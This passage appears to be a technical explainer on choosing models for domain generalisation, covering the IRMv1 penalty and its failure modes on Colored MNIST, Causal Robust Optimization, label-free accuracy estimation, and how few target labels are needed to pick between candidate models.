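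The penalty works against colour because colour's correlation with the label differs between the source domains. Suppose the labels are −1 and +1, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and label. If a classifier outputs +c or −c according to one feature, and that feature has correlation ρ with the label, the derivative is c² − cρ. For non-zero c, this is zero only when c = ρ. Colour has a correlation of 0.8 in one source domain and 0.6 in the other, so no non-zero c makes both derivatives zero. With c = 0.7, for example, they are −0.07 and +0.07. Shape has a correlation of 0.5 in both domains, so c = 0.5 makes both derivatives zero.

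| Classifier | Loss, both domains | Penalty before weighting | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, c = 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.0098 | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| Shape, c = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always zero | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shape classifier overtakes the colour classifier when λ reaches about 25.

### Why the penalty weight brings the selection problem back

The developer still has to choose λ. When λ is zero, IRMv1 is the same as ERM, and settings close to zero score better in source validation, as the DomainBed results showed.

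The settings behind IRM's original 66.9% accuracy came from a search that used the target domain. *Fishr* (2021) reuses these settings and reports that they were chosen from 50 random trials. They include a penalty weight λ of about 91,257, switched on after 190 warm-up steps. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues explain that the winning trial was the one with the highest minimum accuracy over the source and target domains. They know of no principled way to choose λ without target data.

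A very large λ is also unsafe. The last row of the table shows that a network that always outputs zero has no penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the loss term to rule out this network, and with exact distributions it does. In a finite sample, however, shape agrees with the label slightly more often in one domain than in another, so with three or more source domains there may be no useful classifier with a penalty of exactly zero.

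Kamath and colleagues show this with three domains in which colour-flip rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a quarter of the labels are wrong. To imitate sampling error, they changed the label noise rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and moved the colour-flip rates by similar amounts. As λ increased, the solution stayed close to the one for the exact rates, then jumped to zero output for every image. By the calculation above, a pure shape classifier has a penalty of about 0.00005 here and a loss 0.375 lower than that of the zero-output classifier, so the zero-output classifier has the better total score once λ exceeds roughly 7,000. Using colour slightly as well can delay the collapse to a larger λ but cannot prevent it.

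Selecting a model by its IRMv1 objective does not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks with IRMv1 and 100 with ERM on the standard Colored MNIST domains, drawing settings at random from the 2019 ranges. The IRMv1 networks generally had a much lower target loss than the ERM networks. But the IRMv1 network with the lowest objective on the sources, with λ set to one million, did notably worse on the target than always outputting zero. Memorisation may be the reason, since it brings the loss and the penalty close to zero.

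A developer could also exclude small values of λ from the search, so that no candidate resembles ERM. Choosing the minimum λ poses the same problem as choosing an accuracy floor. It must be high enough to stop the model from relying on colour but low enough to avoid the collapse. How high it must be depends on how much colour's reliability differs between the source domains, which the developer cannot measure when the misleading feature is unknown.

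### When the penalty works

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, kept the 2019 settings and varied the data. In one experiment, they held the average colour-flip rate of the two source domains at 0.2 and increased the difference between the two rates. IRMv1 did better than ERM whenever the rates differed, and better than chance from a difference of 0.05. As the difference grew, its accuracy approached the 70.6% of a greyscale network. The settings had already been tuned on the target, so the experiment shows how well the penalty can work with a good λ, but not whether a developer would find one.

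In a second experiment, they also made shape unstable by giving the source domains different label noise rates, averaging 25%. The colour-flip rates stayed at 0.1 and 0.2.

| Difference in label noise | IRMv1 accuracy on the reversed domain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2% |
| 0.05 | 70.4% |
| 0.10 | about 50% |
| Well above 0.10 | falls towards ERM's accuracy |

Accuracy is no better than guessing when shape varies as much between the source domains as colour does. As the variation in shape increases further, IRMv1 increasingly favours colour, because the penalty favours whichever feature varies less, whether or not it is the real sign of the label. If the visible signs of a tumour differed more between the company's two source hospitals than the link between scanner and diagnosis did, IRMv1 would push the classifier towards relying on the scanner.

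Choe and colleagues also built a text version of Colored MNIST from a standard set of sentences labelled as positive or negative. A quarter of the labels are wrong, and the final punctuation mark replaces colour as the misleading feature. In the source domains, a full stop usually goes with a positive label and an exclamation mark with a negative one. This reverses in the target domain.

| Method | Average accuracy on held-out source data | Accuracy on the reversed domain |
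|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.5% | 30.4% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 61.4% |
| ERM trained without the added punctuation | 62.3% | 61.5% |

IRMv1 did as well as a model trained without the misleading punctuation, although its 61.4% accuracy is only about nine points better than always guessing the more common label. Source validation would have rejected IRMv1, since ERM scored more than 16 points higher on held-out source data.

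### Satisfying the penalty without ignoring the feature

IRMv1 tests only whether a classifier's outputs have the best overall scale in each domain. This condition is weaker than the one in the ideal form of IRM, so a classifier can use the spurious feature and still have zero penalty. Chen and colleagues give an example of such a classifier, and Kamath and colleagues work out when such classifiers exist.

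Suppose a classifier outputs u in favour of the shared label when shape and colour agree, and v in favour of shape's label when they disagree. With squared loss and a label noise rate of η, the penalty is zero in every domain, whatever the colour-flip rate, in three cases. The classifier always outputs zero, or it ignores colour (u = v = 1 − 2η), or

u + v = 1 / (1 − 2η) and u² + v² = 1

The last case is the problem because u and v differ, which makes the output depend on colour. Two numbers whose squares add up to 1 cannot have a sum above √2, so these solutions exist only if 1/(1 − 2η) is at most √2, meaning the noise rate η is at most 14.6%. Standard Colored MNIST has a noise rate of 25%, so it has no such solutions.

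At 10% noise, with colour-flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25 in the sources, the zero-penalty classifier with the lowest loss has u = 0.96 and v = 0.29. Its loss on a reversed domain is 0.38, against 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for a pure shape classifier. More source domains would not help if their colour-flip rates were all below 0.28. But because u and v are both positive, the classifier still predicts whatever shape indicates, so it is as accurate as the pure shape classifier and only its confidence is wrong. On real images, where a badly written digit gives weak evidence, misplaced confidence in colour could also change some predictions. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks in this setting, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same target loss.

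A network can also satisfy an invariance condition on the source domains and violate it elsewhere. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan et al., 2022) found that most algorithms fail on Colored MNIST because they reach invariance only on the source domains. Checking those models for invariance on source data would therefore not reveal the problem.

Even when every candidate is invariant, the one that scores best on the source domains can score worse than another on the target. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features, each of which is right 65% of the time in every domain when it gives an indication. Feature A gives an indication in two thirds of examples everywhere, while the share for feature B varies. If B gives one in 87% of source examples but only 7% of target examples, a classifier based on B scores 63% on the sources and 51% on the target,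 while one based on A scores 60% on both. Source validation picks B, and so does IRM. The same could happen with a genuine sign of disease that is visible on most scans from the first two hospitals but rarely shows up on the third hospital's older machine.

### Bounding the target loss with causal assumptions

Another approach is to describe the plausible target domains and train for the worst of them. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024) start from a causal diagram that shows which variables influence which others and which causal mechanisms may differ between domains. The diagram and the source data usually do not determine a classifier's loss on the target, but they can give an upper bound on it.

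In one example, the label depends on ten causes and some noise. A variable W reveals the noise almost perfectly in the source domains but not in the target. Another variable, Z, is an effect of the label, and the mechanism that produces Z is the same in the source and target domains.

| Classifier uses | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
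| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Source validation picks the first classifier, which is close to guessing on the target. The third is nearly as good on the sources and far better on the target, even though it uses none of the label's causes. A developer who kept only causal features would score 16 points lower on the target than one who used Z.

The same paper introduced Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), a training procedure that looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. In 2026, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim adapted it to images and text, where nobody can draw a diagram over individual pixels or words.

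### How Causal Robust Optimization works

The 2026 version splits each prediction into two steps. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim explain them with a survey in which people answer moral questions. To predict the answer to a question x, a model can first infer what kind of person u probably responded to it, and then predict what such a person would say:

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) · P(y | x, u)

*Abduction* is the inference about the person, and *deduction* is the prediction made from it. Abduction varies by domain because a different panel may attract different people. Deduction stays the same across domains, on the assumption that the same kind of person gives the same answers on any panel.

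We can estimate the combined prediction from source data, but not its two parts. Suppose 60% of a panel answers yes to a question. Perhaps 60% of respondents are of a type that always says yes and the rest always say no, or perhaps half are of a type that says yes 80% of the time and the other half say yes 40% of the time. If only 20% of a new panel belongs to the first type, 20% of its answers would be yes under the first explanation and 48% under the second. CRO trains a classifier to do as well as possible under the worst of many such explanations.

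It generates the possible targets by altering the internal features of a trained network. Let W be the feature vector of an image. A matrix Aₛ reads the abduction part from W in domain s, and a matrix D reads the deduction part in all domains. A *transplant* from domain s to domain s′ replaces W with

W + L(Aₛ − Aₛ′)ᵀW

where L is a matrix such that AₛᵀL is the identity for every domain and DᵀL is zero. The first condition makes the altered vector give the same abduction reading in domain s′ as the original gave in s. The second leaves the deduction reading unchanged.

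Training then has the form of a game between a *learner*, which is the classifier's final layer, and an *adversary*, which is a search for difficult targets:

1. Train a network with ERM on the pooled source data.
2. Let the adversary search for matrices and target labels that give the current learner the highest loss. Penalise it if its labels do not fit the source data or if features transplanted between source domains land far from real ones.
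3. Add the resulting target distribution to a collection.
4. Retrain the learner to minimise its highest loss over the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until that highest loss stops changing.

With the reversed domain as the target, the loop usually ended after three to six rounds.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that with unlimited source data and perfect optimisation, the procedure approaches the lowest possible worst-case loss over the plausible targets. The proof needs five assumptions:

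- All domains share a causal structure in which a hidden variable influences both the input and the label.
- Labels are binary and there are finitely many possible inputs.
- Deduction is the same in every domain, including the target.
- Both steps are simple functions of the network's features, a softmax for abduction and a sigmoid for deduction, each applied to a linear combination.
- Every transplanted feature vector matches an input that can occur in the domain it was moved to.

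The guarantee depends most on the last assumption, called closure. The penalty in step 2 encourages closure between source domains, but a developer has to assume it holds for the target. If transplanted vectors differ from real ones by a small distance, the worst-case loss rises at most in proportion to that distance, under some conditions on the classifier. The guarantee uses assumptions in place of the missing target data, so it does not contradict the earlier proof that no source-only rule is safe for every target.

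### Which models entered the selection

CRO scored 76.0% on the "-90%" domain under source validation, where DomainBed's fourteen algorithms scored about 10%. Source validation would have chosen a colour-based candidate over CRO's, because it would have had about 85% accuracy on the sources. According to the appendix, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim trained one ERM network for 500 steps in each repetition and saved it. They then ran the CRO loop from that network with twenty hyperparameter settings and chose the setting with the highest source-validation accuracy.

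The choice was therefore among twenty refined models. The appendix does not state explicitly whether the saved ERM network was also eligible, but the result implies that it was not. That network would almost certainly have relied on colour and scored higher than the refined models on the source domains. None of the refined models can have relied on colour, because if source validation had picked such a model in just one of the three repetitions, the average would have been about 54%.

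So source validation worked because training had already removed every candidate that relied on colour. The original ERM network may still have contained the shape features the refined models needed, since Krueger and colleagues found that such networks keep learning shape while they classify by colour. CRO retrains only the final layer, which can then rely on shape.

The comparison with IRM is uneven because DomainBed's IRM pools include models that differ little from ERM. Every CRO setting runs the adversary for several rounds, so no CRO candidate is close to ERM. A fairer test would either remove weak penalties from IRM's range or add the ERM network to CRO's pool. If the ERM network were added, the model chosen by source validation would probably score about 10% again. A developer who accepts CRO's assumptions has a good reason to leave that network out, since the loop is meant to correct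 it, but would be basing that decision on the assumptions rather than the validation data.

### Why 76% is higher than expected

CRO's 76.0% is above both the 75% limit for shape and the 73% or so that shape-based networks usually reach. Its standard error is 0.7 points, so chance could explain the excess over 75%, but is less likely to explain the three points over 73%.

The source errors suggest another explanation, which is that many CRO checkpoints partly use colour in reverse. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report that with "-90%" as the target, many of these checkpoints had source errors of 0.35 to 0.42 and target errors of 0.22 to 0.30. A classifier that used only shape would have an error of about 0.27 on both, so these models do much worse on the sources than they would by using shape alone.

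The two-feature formula can be extended to check this. Suppose a candidate follows shape whenever shape and colour disagree, but predicts the opposite of both in a share t of the cases where they agree. Its accuracy is

a − t(a + q − 1)

where a is shape's agreement rate and q is colour's. Taking a as 0.73 to allow for misread digits gives 0.73 − 0.58t on the sources and 0.73 + 0.17t on the target. With t = 0.18, these come to about 63% and 76%, which fits both the reported errors and the final score.

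This is an inference, because the paper does not give the source accuracy of the selected models, but it fits how CRO works. The learner trains only on the adversary's invented targets, and if colour is reversed in the worst of them, the learner does better by predicting against colour. Such models also fail Krueger and colleagues' check that source accuracy is higher than target accuracy. On a target where colour did not reverse and agreed with the label 90% of the time, the same model would score about 62%, well below a plain shape classifier.

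### Results on photographs and drawings

CRO loses its large advantage on datasets without a built-in reversal. The PACS and OfficeHome columns show accuracy averaged over four targets, all with source validation.

| Method | Colored MNIST, "-90%" | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 86.2% | 68.7% |
| CRO | 76.0% | 84.6% | 69.3% |

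On PACS, CRO scored slightly below ERM, but the gap was smaller than the uncertainty in CRO's average. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that changing from photographs to sketches also alters how an object's appearance relates to its label, which breaks the assumption that deduction stays the same. Source validation also gave little basis for choosing among the CRO checkpoints, because their source errors were all between 0.02 and 0.05, while their target errors could differ by about 0.2 at the same source error.

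CRO had the highest average on OfficeHome, but its lead over CORAL is about equal to the standard error of CRO's average. Its lead over ERM is clearer, at 2.8 points. Some of that lead may come from the starting network, because Jalaldoust and Bareinboim started with a ResNet-50 pretrained with AugMix, a data augmentation method that improves robustness, and took the other methods' scores from the 2021 DomainBed paper.

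Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also tested the assumptions on answers that a language model gave to 680 moral dilemmas while following instructions to hold particular values. The assumptions held, but the researchers had designed the data to satisfy them. They describe the test as a check on their method's internal consistency, not as evidence that the assumptions hold for PACS, OfficeHome or other real data.

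## Using unlabelled or labelled data from the target domain

The methods so far use assumptions in place of target data. If the third hospital sends some scans before the product goes live, the company can check those assumptions or do without them. Scans without diagnoses are easier to get, and they can show that something has changed, but not which candidate model to choose. A few scans with diagnoses are often enough to make that choice.

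### What unlabelled images reveal

Suppose one candidate model for Colored MNIST follows colour and another follows shape. They disagree on 32.5% of the pooled source images. In the "-90%" domain, only the shape model is right on 67.5% of images and only the colour model on 2.5%, so they disagree on 70%. A developer can count disagreements without labels, and with 50 target images the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the increase from 32.5% is easy to detect. Looking at each feature separately would miss the change, because in every domain about half the images are red and about half show low digits.

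The disagreement rate also limits how much the choice matters, because two candidates' accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of images on which they disagree. If the company's two favourites disagree on 1% of the third hospital's scans, picking the wrong one lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the company can choose the faster one. If they disagree on 70%, the wrong choice could lower accuracy by as much as 70 points.

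### Why the images cannot settle the choice

Suppose someone swaps every recorded label in the target domain, 0 for 1 and 1 for 0, and leaves the images alone.

| | Actual target | Target with labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the rules | 70% | 70% |
| Colour rule's accuracy | 10% | 90% |
| Shape rule's accuracy | 75% | 25% |

The other candidate is now better. A selection rule that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target images gets the same input in both cases, so it picks the same candidate in both and is wrong in one.

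A milder change than swapping every label has the same effect. If shape and colour err independently, they disagree at a rate of d = a + q − 2aq, where a and q are the rates at which shape and colour agree with the label. If the developer assumes that shape is still right 75% of the time, a disagreement rate of 0.70 gives q = (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.5 = 0.10, which is correct. If the developer assumes instead that colour is still right 85% of the time, the result is a = (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.7 = 0.21. The developer can tell from the images that shape and colour no longer usually agree, but not which of them changed. Anyone who can read digits knows to trust shape, but it may be less obvious which of two patterns in a scan is the real sign of disease.

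Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. When the classifier can be any function, source data and target inputs determine its target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift allow just one relation between input and label in the target. So no method of estimating accuracy from these data works for every kind of shift.

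In their example, each class is a cloud of points, the clouds overlap, and more of the target's points fall in one cloud. This could be *label shift*, where that class is more common in the target but its inputs look the same as before, or *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs has changed but each input keeps its old label probabilities. Both assumptions fit the data equally well, but they imply different error rates for every classifier.

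### Weighting validation images by their density

A developer who assumes covariate shift can correct for it. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, trace this approach to papers by Shimodaira in 2000 and by Sugiyama and colleagues in 2007. Each source example x gets the weight

p_target(x) / p_source(x)

so that examples resembling the target's count for more. If the third hospital has older patients and age is visible in the scans, these weights make scans of older patients count for more in validation. The method needs every kind of target input to occur in the sources, and the label's relation to the input must stay fixed.

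On Colored MNIST the second condition fails. The weights depend only on whether an image's colour and shape point to the same label.

| Images | Source share | Target share | Weight | Colour rule right, source / target | Shape rule right, source / target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape agree | 0.675 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 94% / 25% | 94% / 25% |
| Colour and shape disagree | 0.325 | 0.70 | 2.15 | 65% / 4% | 35% / 96% |

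The weighted validation accuracy is 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.70 × 0.65, or 74%, for the colour rule and 53% for the shape rule. Weighting therefore increases the colour rule's lead from 10 points to more than 21, because it puts more weight on the images where colour and shape conflict, and the colour rule did better on those images in the sources. The weights described earlier for a known feature avoid this because they also depend on the label.

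### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A network's confidence in its own predictions is another possible guide to its accuracy. Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Give each prediction a confidence score, such as the highest class probability.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of source validation examples below it equals the network's source error rate.
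3. Estimate the target error rate as the share of unlabelled target examples below the same threshold.

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for some of their tests. Average confidence uses the network's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The method in the last column estimates the error rate as the share of examples on which two networks trained in the same way disagree.

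| Target data | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected test set | 2.9 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| Other digit collections, for a network trained on MNIST | 3.5 | 14.8 | 24.4 |
| Objects of subtypes absent from the sources | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

These results are good apart from the last row. They come from keeping one network fixed and changing the target data, so they don't directly measure how well ATC ranks candidates. But errors of three points would rarely hide a difference as large as the one between colour and shape.

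Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC can handle a spurious feature in a simple case. A linear classifier uses one feature that predicts the label perfectly but with varying strength, and a second that agrees with the label at a rate that changes between domains. The second feature disagrees with the label on every low-confidence example. When this disagreement becomes more common in the target, errors and low-confidence predictions increase in proportion, so ATC's accuracy estimate stays correct even if the correlation reverses. The estimate becomes too high if the strongest values of the first feature disappear from the target.

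The proof doesn't cover Colored MNIST, where shape predicts only 75% of the labels. We can roughly work out what ATC would do there with a network that always follows colour but is less confident when shape indicates the other label. The network's source error is 15%, so ATC sets its threshold to put 15% of source images below it. These all come from the 32.5% of source images where shape and colour conflict, which puts 46% of conflicting images below the threshold. If the same fraction holds in the target, where 70% of images conflict, the estimated error is 0.46 × 0.70, or 32%. The estimated accuracy is then 68%, while the true accuracy is 10%.

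For a network that uses only shape, confidence depends on how clearly someone wrote the digit, which does not change between domains, so ATC correctly estimates 75%. A developer comparing the two networks would choose the shape network, but only by luck, because the estimates would be the same if all the target labels were swapped, and shape would then be the wrong choice. A network that used only colour would have the same confidence for every image, so its estimate would stay at 85% and the developer would choose it over the shape network.

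### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The disagreement method in the table does even worse on Colored MNIST. Two networks that both rely on colour agree on nearly every image, so the method estimates an accuracy close to 100%.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a more careful method. When many networks' source and target accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the sources and on the target usually lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no target labels, so a developer can check whether the agreement rates lie on a line and, if they do, fit that line and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. The paper reports that the pattern held across a wide range of networks and benchmarks, but explicitly does not claim it is universal.

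On Colored MNIST, the check would pass but the estimates would be wrong. Two candidates that differ on a share δ of the conflicts agree on 1 − 0.325δ of source images and 1 − 0.70δ of target images. Plotted against each other, these agreement rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, while the accuracies of the same candidates lie on a steeply falling one. The agreement line predicts a target accuracy of 68% for the colour rule and 46% for the shape rule.

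A rising line also preserves the order of the candidates, so in this simple form the method always picks the candidate that source validation would have picked. The company can use it to estimate accuracy at the third hospital if the ranking carries over, but can't use it to detect that the ranking has reversed.

### Learning when to trust a feature

Unlabelled target data are more useful to a developer whose training data include cases where the feature failed. Zuo and Wang's method uses such cases to learn which variables to trust in a new environment:

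1. Fit one predictor for each subset of the measured variables, using all the training data.
2. Measure every predictor's error in every training environment.
3. Summarise each environment's inputs, for example by their variances and correlations.
4. Train a rule that uses the summary to choose the predictor with the lowest error.
5. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled data and apply the rule.

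The predictors form a pool of candidates, so this is a form of model selection. Zuo and Wang illustrate it with an outcome Y that has two causes, C₁ and C₂, of which only C₂ is measured:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

X does not cause Y, but it carries information about the missing C₁, so including it usually improves predictions. When X becomes too noisy, including it makes predictions worse. If all the noise terms and causes have variance 1 in training, their formula implies that a developer should drop X once the variance of its noise exceeds 3. The extra noise raises the variance of X, which the developer can measure without labels.

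However, the variance of X also rises if C₁ becomes more variable, and in that case X becomes more useful. The measured inputs can have exactly the same distribution in the two cases. Zuo and Wang point out that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can then choose correctly in both. This is a less extreme version of the label-swapping example, and it could easily arise in practice. For example, a blood marker may vary more at the third hospital because the patients there differ more from one another or because the laboratory is less precise.

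Tests of the method used hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with each of 730 days treated as an environment, and census incomes, with 51 environments made up of states and Puerto Rico. The table shows mean squared errors.

| Method | Bike rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all variables | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not run |
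| Choosing variables by environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Adjusting every coefficient by environment | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Choosing variables reduced the error by 3.7% on bike rentals and 0.4% on incomes, though the income differences are small compared with the variation between test folds. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only variables whose relation to the outcome is stable, found none and predicted a constant. It therefore did much worse than a model fitted without regard to stability.

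Adjusting every coefficient did best on both datasets, but it is riskier in an unfamiliar environment. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of each state with a fixed one, adjusting every coefficient gave an error of 24.11 in Alaska, while choosing variables gave 0.89.

The company could not train such a rule on two hospitals, because the training would need many environments, including some in which the misleading feature fails. Likewise, adaptive risk minimisation used colour correctly in DomainBed only when the reversed domain was among the sources.

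### Training on unlabelled target images

A developer can also train on unlabelled target images by guessing their labels. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) fit a classifier to each of ten random subsamples of the source data, then label the target images with a weighted mixture of the classifiers' predictions. They train the final model to minimise its loss while an adversary chooses the mixture weights and small changes to the images' features that maximise it.

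The method did well when only the appearance of the images changed. A network trained on photographed house numbers scored 59.6% on handwritten digits, and the method raised this to 92.0% with 100 unlabelled target images per digit. Kim and colleagues also ran it on three datasets with spurious features, using the smallest group in each as the target: waterbirds on land, blond men, and green images of class 0 in a version of Colored MNIST.

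| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled target images | 56 | 1,387 | 2,998 |
| ERM on source data | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| New method, tuned with ten target labels per class | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| New method, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO, trained with target labels | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large for so few images. But each target contains only one class, so a model could also improve its score by predicting that class more often.

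The method barely helped on the Colored MNIST variant, probably because the guessed labels come from the source classifiers. If all ten classifiers rely on colour, so does every mixture of them, and the model trains on wrong labels whatever weights the adversary chooses. Tuning with a few target labels could not fix this, because tuning only selects among models trained this way. Group DRO reached 73.1% because it had correct labels for target images during training.

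### Labelling the cases where candidates disagree

When the pool contains a good candidate, a few target labels can be enough to identify it. On the "-90%" domain, shape is right on 0.675 / 0.70, or 96%, of the images where the colour and shape rules disagree. The table shows how often shape is right on most of the labelled images where the rules disagree, both for this domain and for a milder target in which colour still agrees with the label 60% of the time.

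| Labelled disagreements | Colour agreement 0.1 | Colour agreement 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 79.0% |

With five labels from the reversed domain, the developer picks the right rule for it more than 99.9% of the time, whereas a developer who validates on about 9,300 source images picks the wrong one almost every time. In the milder target, the developer needs between 20 and 25 labels to be right 95% of the time, but a mistake there loses only 15 points instead of 65.

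In general, if the two candidates disagree on a share d of examples, and the better one is right on a share π of those disagreements and the other is right on the rest, their accuracies differ by d(2π − 1). Choosing between them therefore takes many labels only when they rarely disagree or are about equally good when they do.

For the company, the procedure would be:

1. Run both candidates on the third hospital's unlabelled scans and collect the scans on which they disagree.
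2. If there are very few, choose on other grounds.
3. Draw a random sample of the disagreements, covering different weeks and machines.
4. Obtain the true diagnosis for each, from someone who has not seen the candidates' predictions.
5. Choose the candidate that is right more often.

Labelling only the scans on which the candidate models disagree saves the most effort when the models make similar predictions. If they differ on 5% of scans, a random sample would need about 400 labelled scans to include 20 on which they disagree.

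Another common approach is to label the cases on which a model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this fails when the model has learned a spurious correlation. The model's uncertainty also reflects that correlation, so it makes confident mistakes on the examples that would expose the problem. A candidate model that relies on a different feature would make different predictions on those examples, however confident the first model is.

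If all twenty candidates follow colour, they make the same mistakes, so the company can't find the flaw by looking at where they disagree. It should therefore also diagnose a few scans drawn at random. A candidate with 10% accuracy has only a 0.2% chance of getting at least half of ten random scans right, so ten diagnoses would expose it. If all the candidates turn out to be flawed, the company would need to train new ones, perhaps using the diagnoses it has just collected.

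### More candidates and repeated checks

Five labels are enough to choose between two very different candidates, but not to choose from a pool of twenty. Suppose the pool has one shape-based candidate and nineteen that guess independently at random, and the developer scores them all on five random images from the target. The shape-based candidate gets all five right 24% of the time, while at least one of the guessers does so 45% of the time.

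By the Hoeffding bound from the first section, measuring the accuracy of twenty candidates to within 10 points with 95% probability takes about 330 random labels, and measuring 2,000 takes about 560. Comparing candidates in pairs can take far fewer. Suppose the best candidate is right on 96% of its disagreements with each of the other nineteen. Labelling five random disagreements per pair, and choosing the candidate that is right on most of them, would then favour the best candidate in all nineteen comparisons at least 98% of the time. This takes at most 95 labels, since some images may serve for several comparisons. Candidates with similar accuracy would take more labels to separate, though the company loses little by confusing them.

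Like the Hoeffding bound, these calculations assume that the developer fixed the candidates before looking at the labels. After enough rounds of retraining and checking against the same labels, a useless model can score well by chance. Among 1,000 models that guess at random, the expected best score on 50 labelled images is about 73%, close to what a real shape-based network scores on Colored MNIST.

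The company can guard against this by deciding in advance how many times it will consult the labels, and by setting aside some labelled scans until it has made its choice. These scans should be a random sample, because accuracy on scans where the candidates disagree shows which candidate is better, but not how often the product will be right.

### Target data in published results

A company that has labelled target data should use them, but a researcher who does so is no longer testing domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that unlimited access to the target domain would make the results meaningless, since a researcher could train on it. Kim and colleagues handle this well by reporting their method's results both with and without tuning on target labels.

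Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much selecting on test data inflates published scores. They split a six-domain dataset into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They then compared the test accuracy of models chosen by source validation and by oracle selection, and called the difference, in percentage points, "leakage".

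| Dataset and test domains | Selecting for one test domain | Selecting for all three together |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Leakage is smaller with several test domains because one setting has to suit all of them. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on more than one domain. No algorithm in DomainBed beat ERM by more than a point on average under source validation, so even these small amounts of leakage could decide which algorithm appears best. Leakage can be far larger when the ranking of candidates reverses, as when IRM gained 48 points from oracle selection on Colored MNIST.

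Zhang, He and colleagues write in *NICO++* that using test data for model selection is still common. They built NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by background and other conditions, partly to reduce this problem. For ERM, they report that using target data in selection gained 3.59 points on VLCS and 2.66 on PACS, but only 0.39 on NICO++. They attribute the smaller gain on NICO++ to its low *concept shift*, meaning the relation between image and label changes little between domains.

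Low concept shift makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but it also removes much of what makes source validation fail. Salaudeen and colleagues want test domains where spurious correlations no longer hold. NICO++ partly provides this in a separate setting, where a background can appear with one class in training and another in testing. ERM scored 74.2% in that setting, compared with 78.0% in one where the main backgrounds had no such correlation with the classes.

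Information about the target can also leak when nobody selects a model using target data. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can use test results to narrow the range of hyperparameters, then run source validation within that range and report the outcome as if they had never used target data. Pretraining can also leak information, because many networks start from weights trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet, which resemble some of the test domains. Much of the score on OfficeHome came from ImageNet, since training only the last layer of such a network gave 67.9% accuracy, while training the whole network on the source domains gave 65.5%.

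Yu and colleagues re-ranked ten algorithms after switching to weights learned without labels and, where the datasets allowed it, using two test domains at a time. Fishr fell from third place to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Yu and colleagues also argue that selecting by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection for any method that claims not to need group labels.
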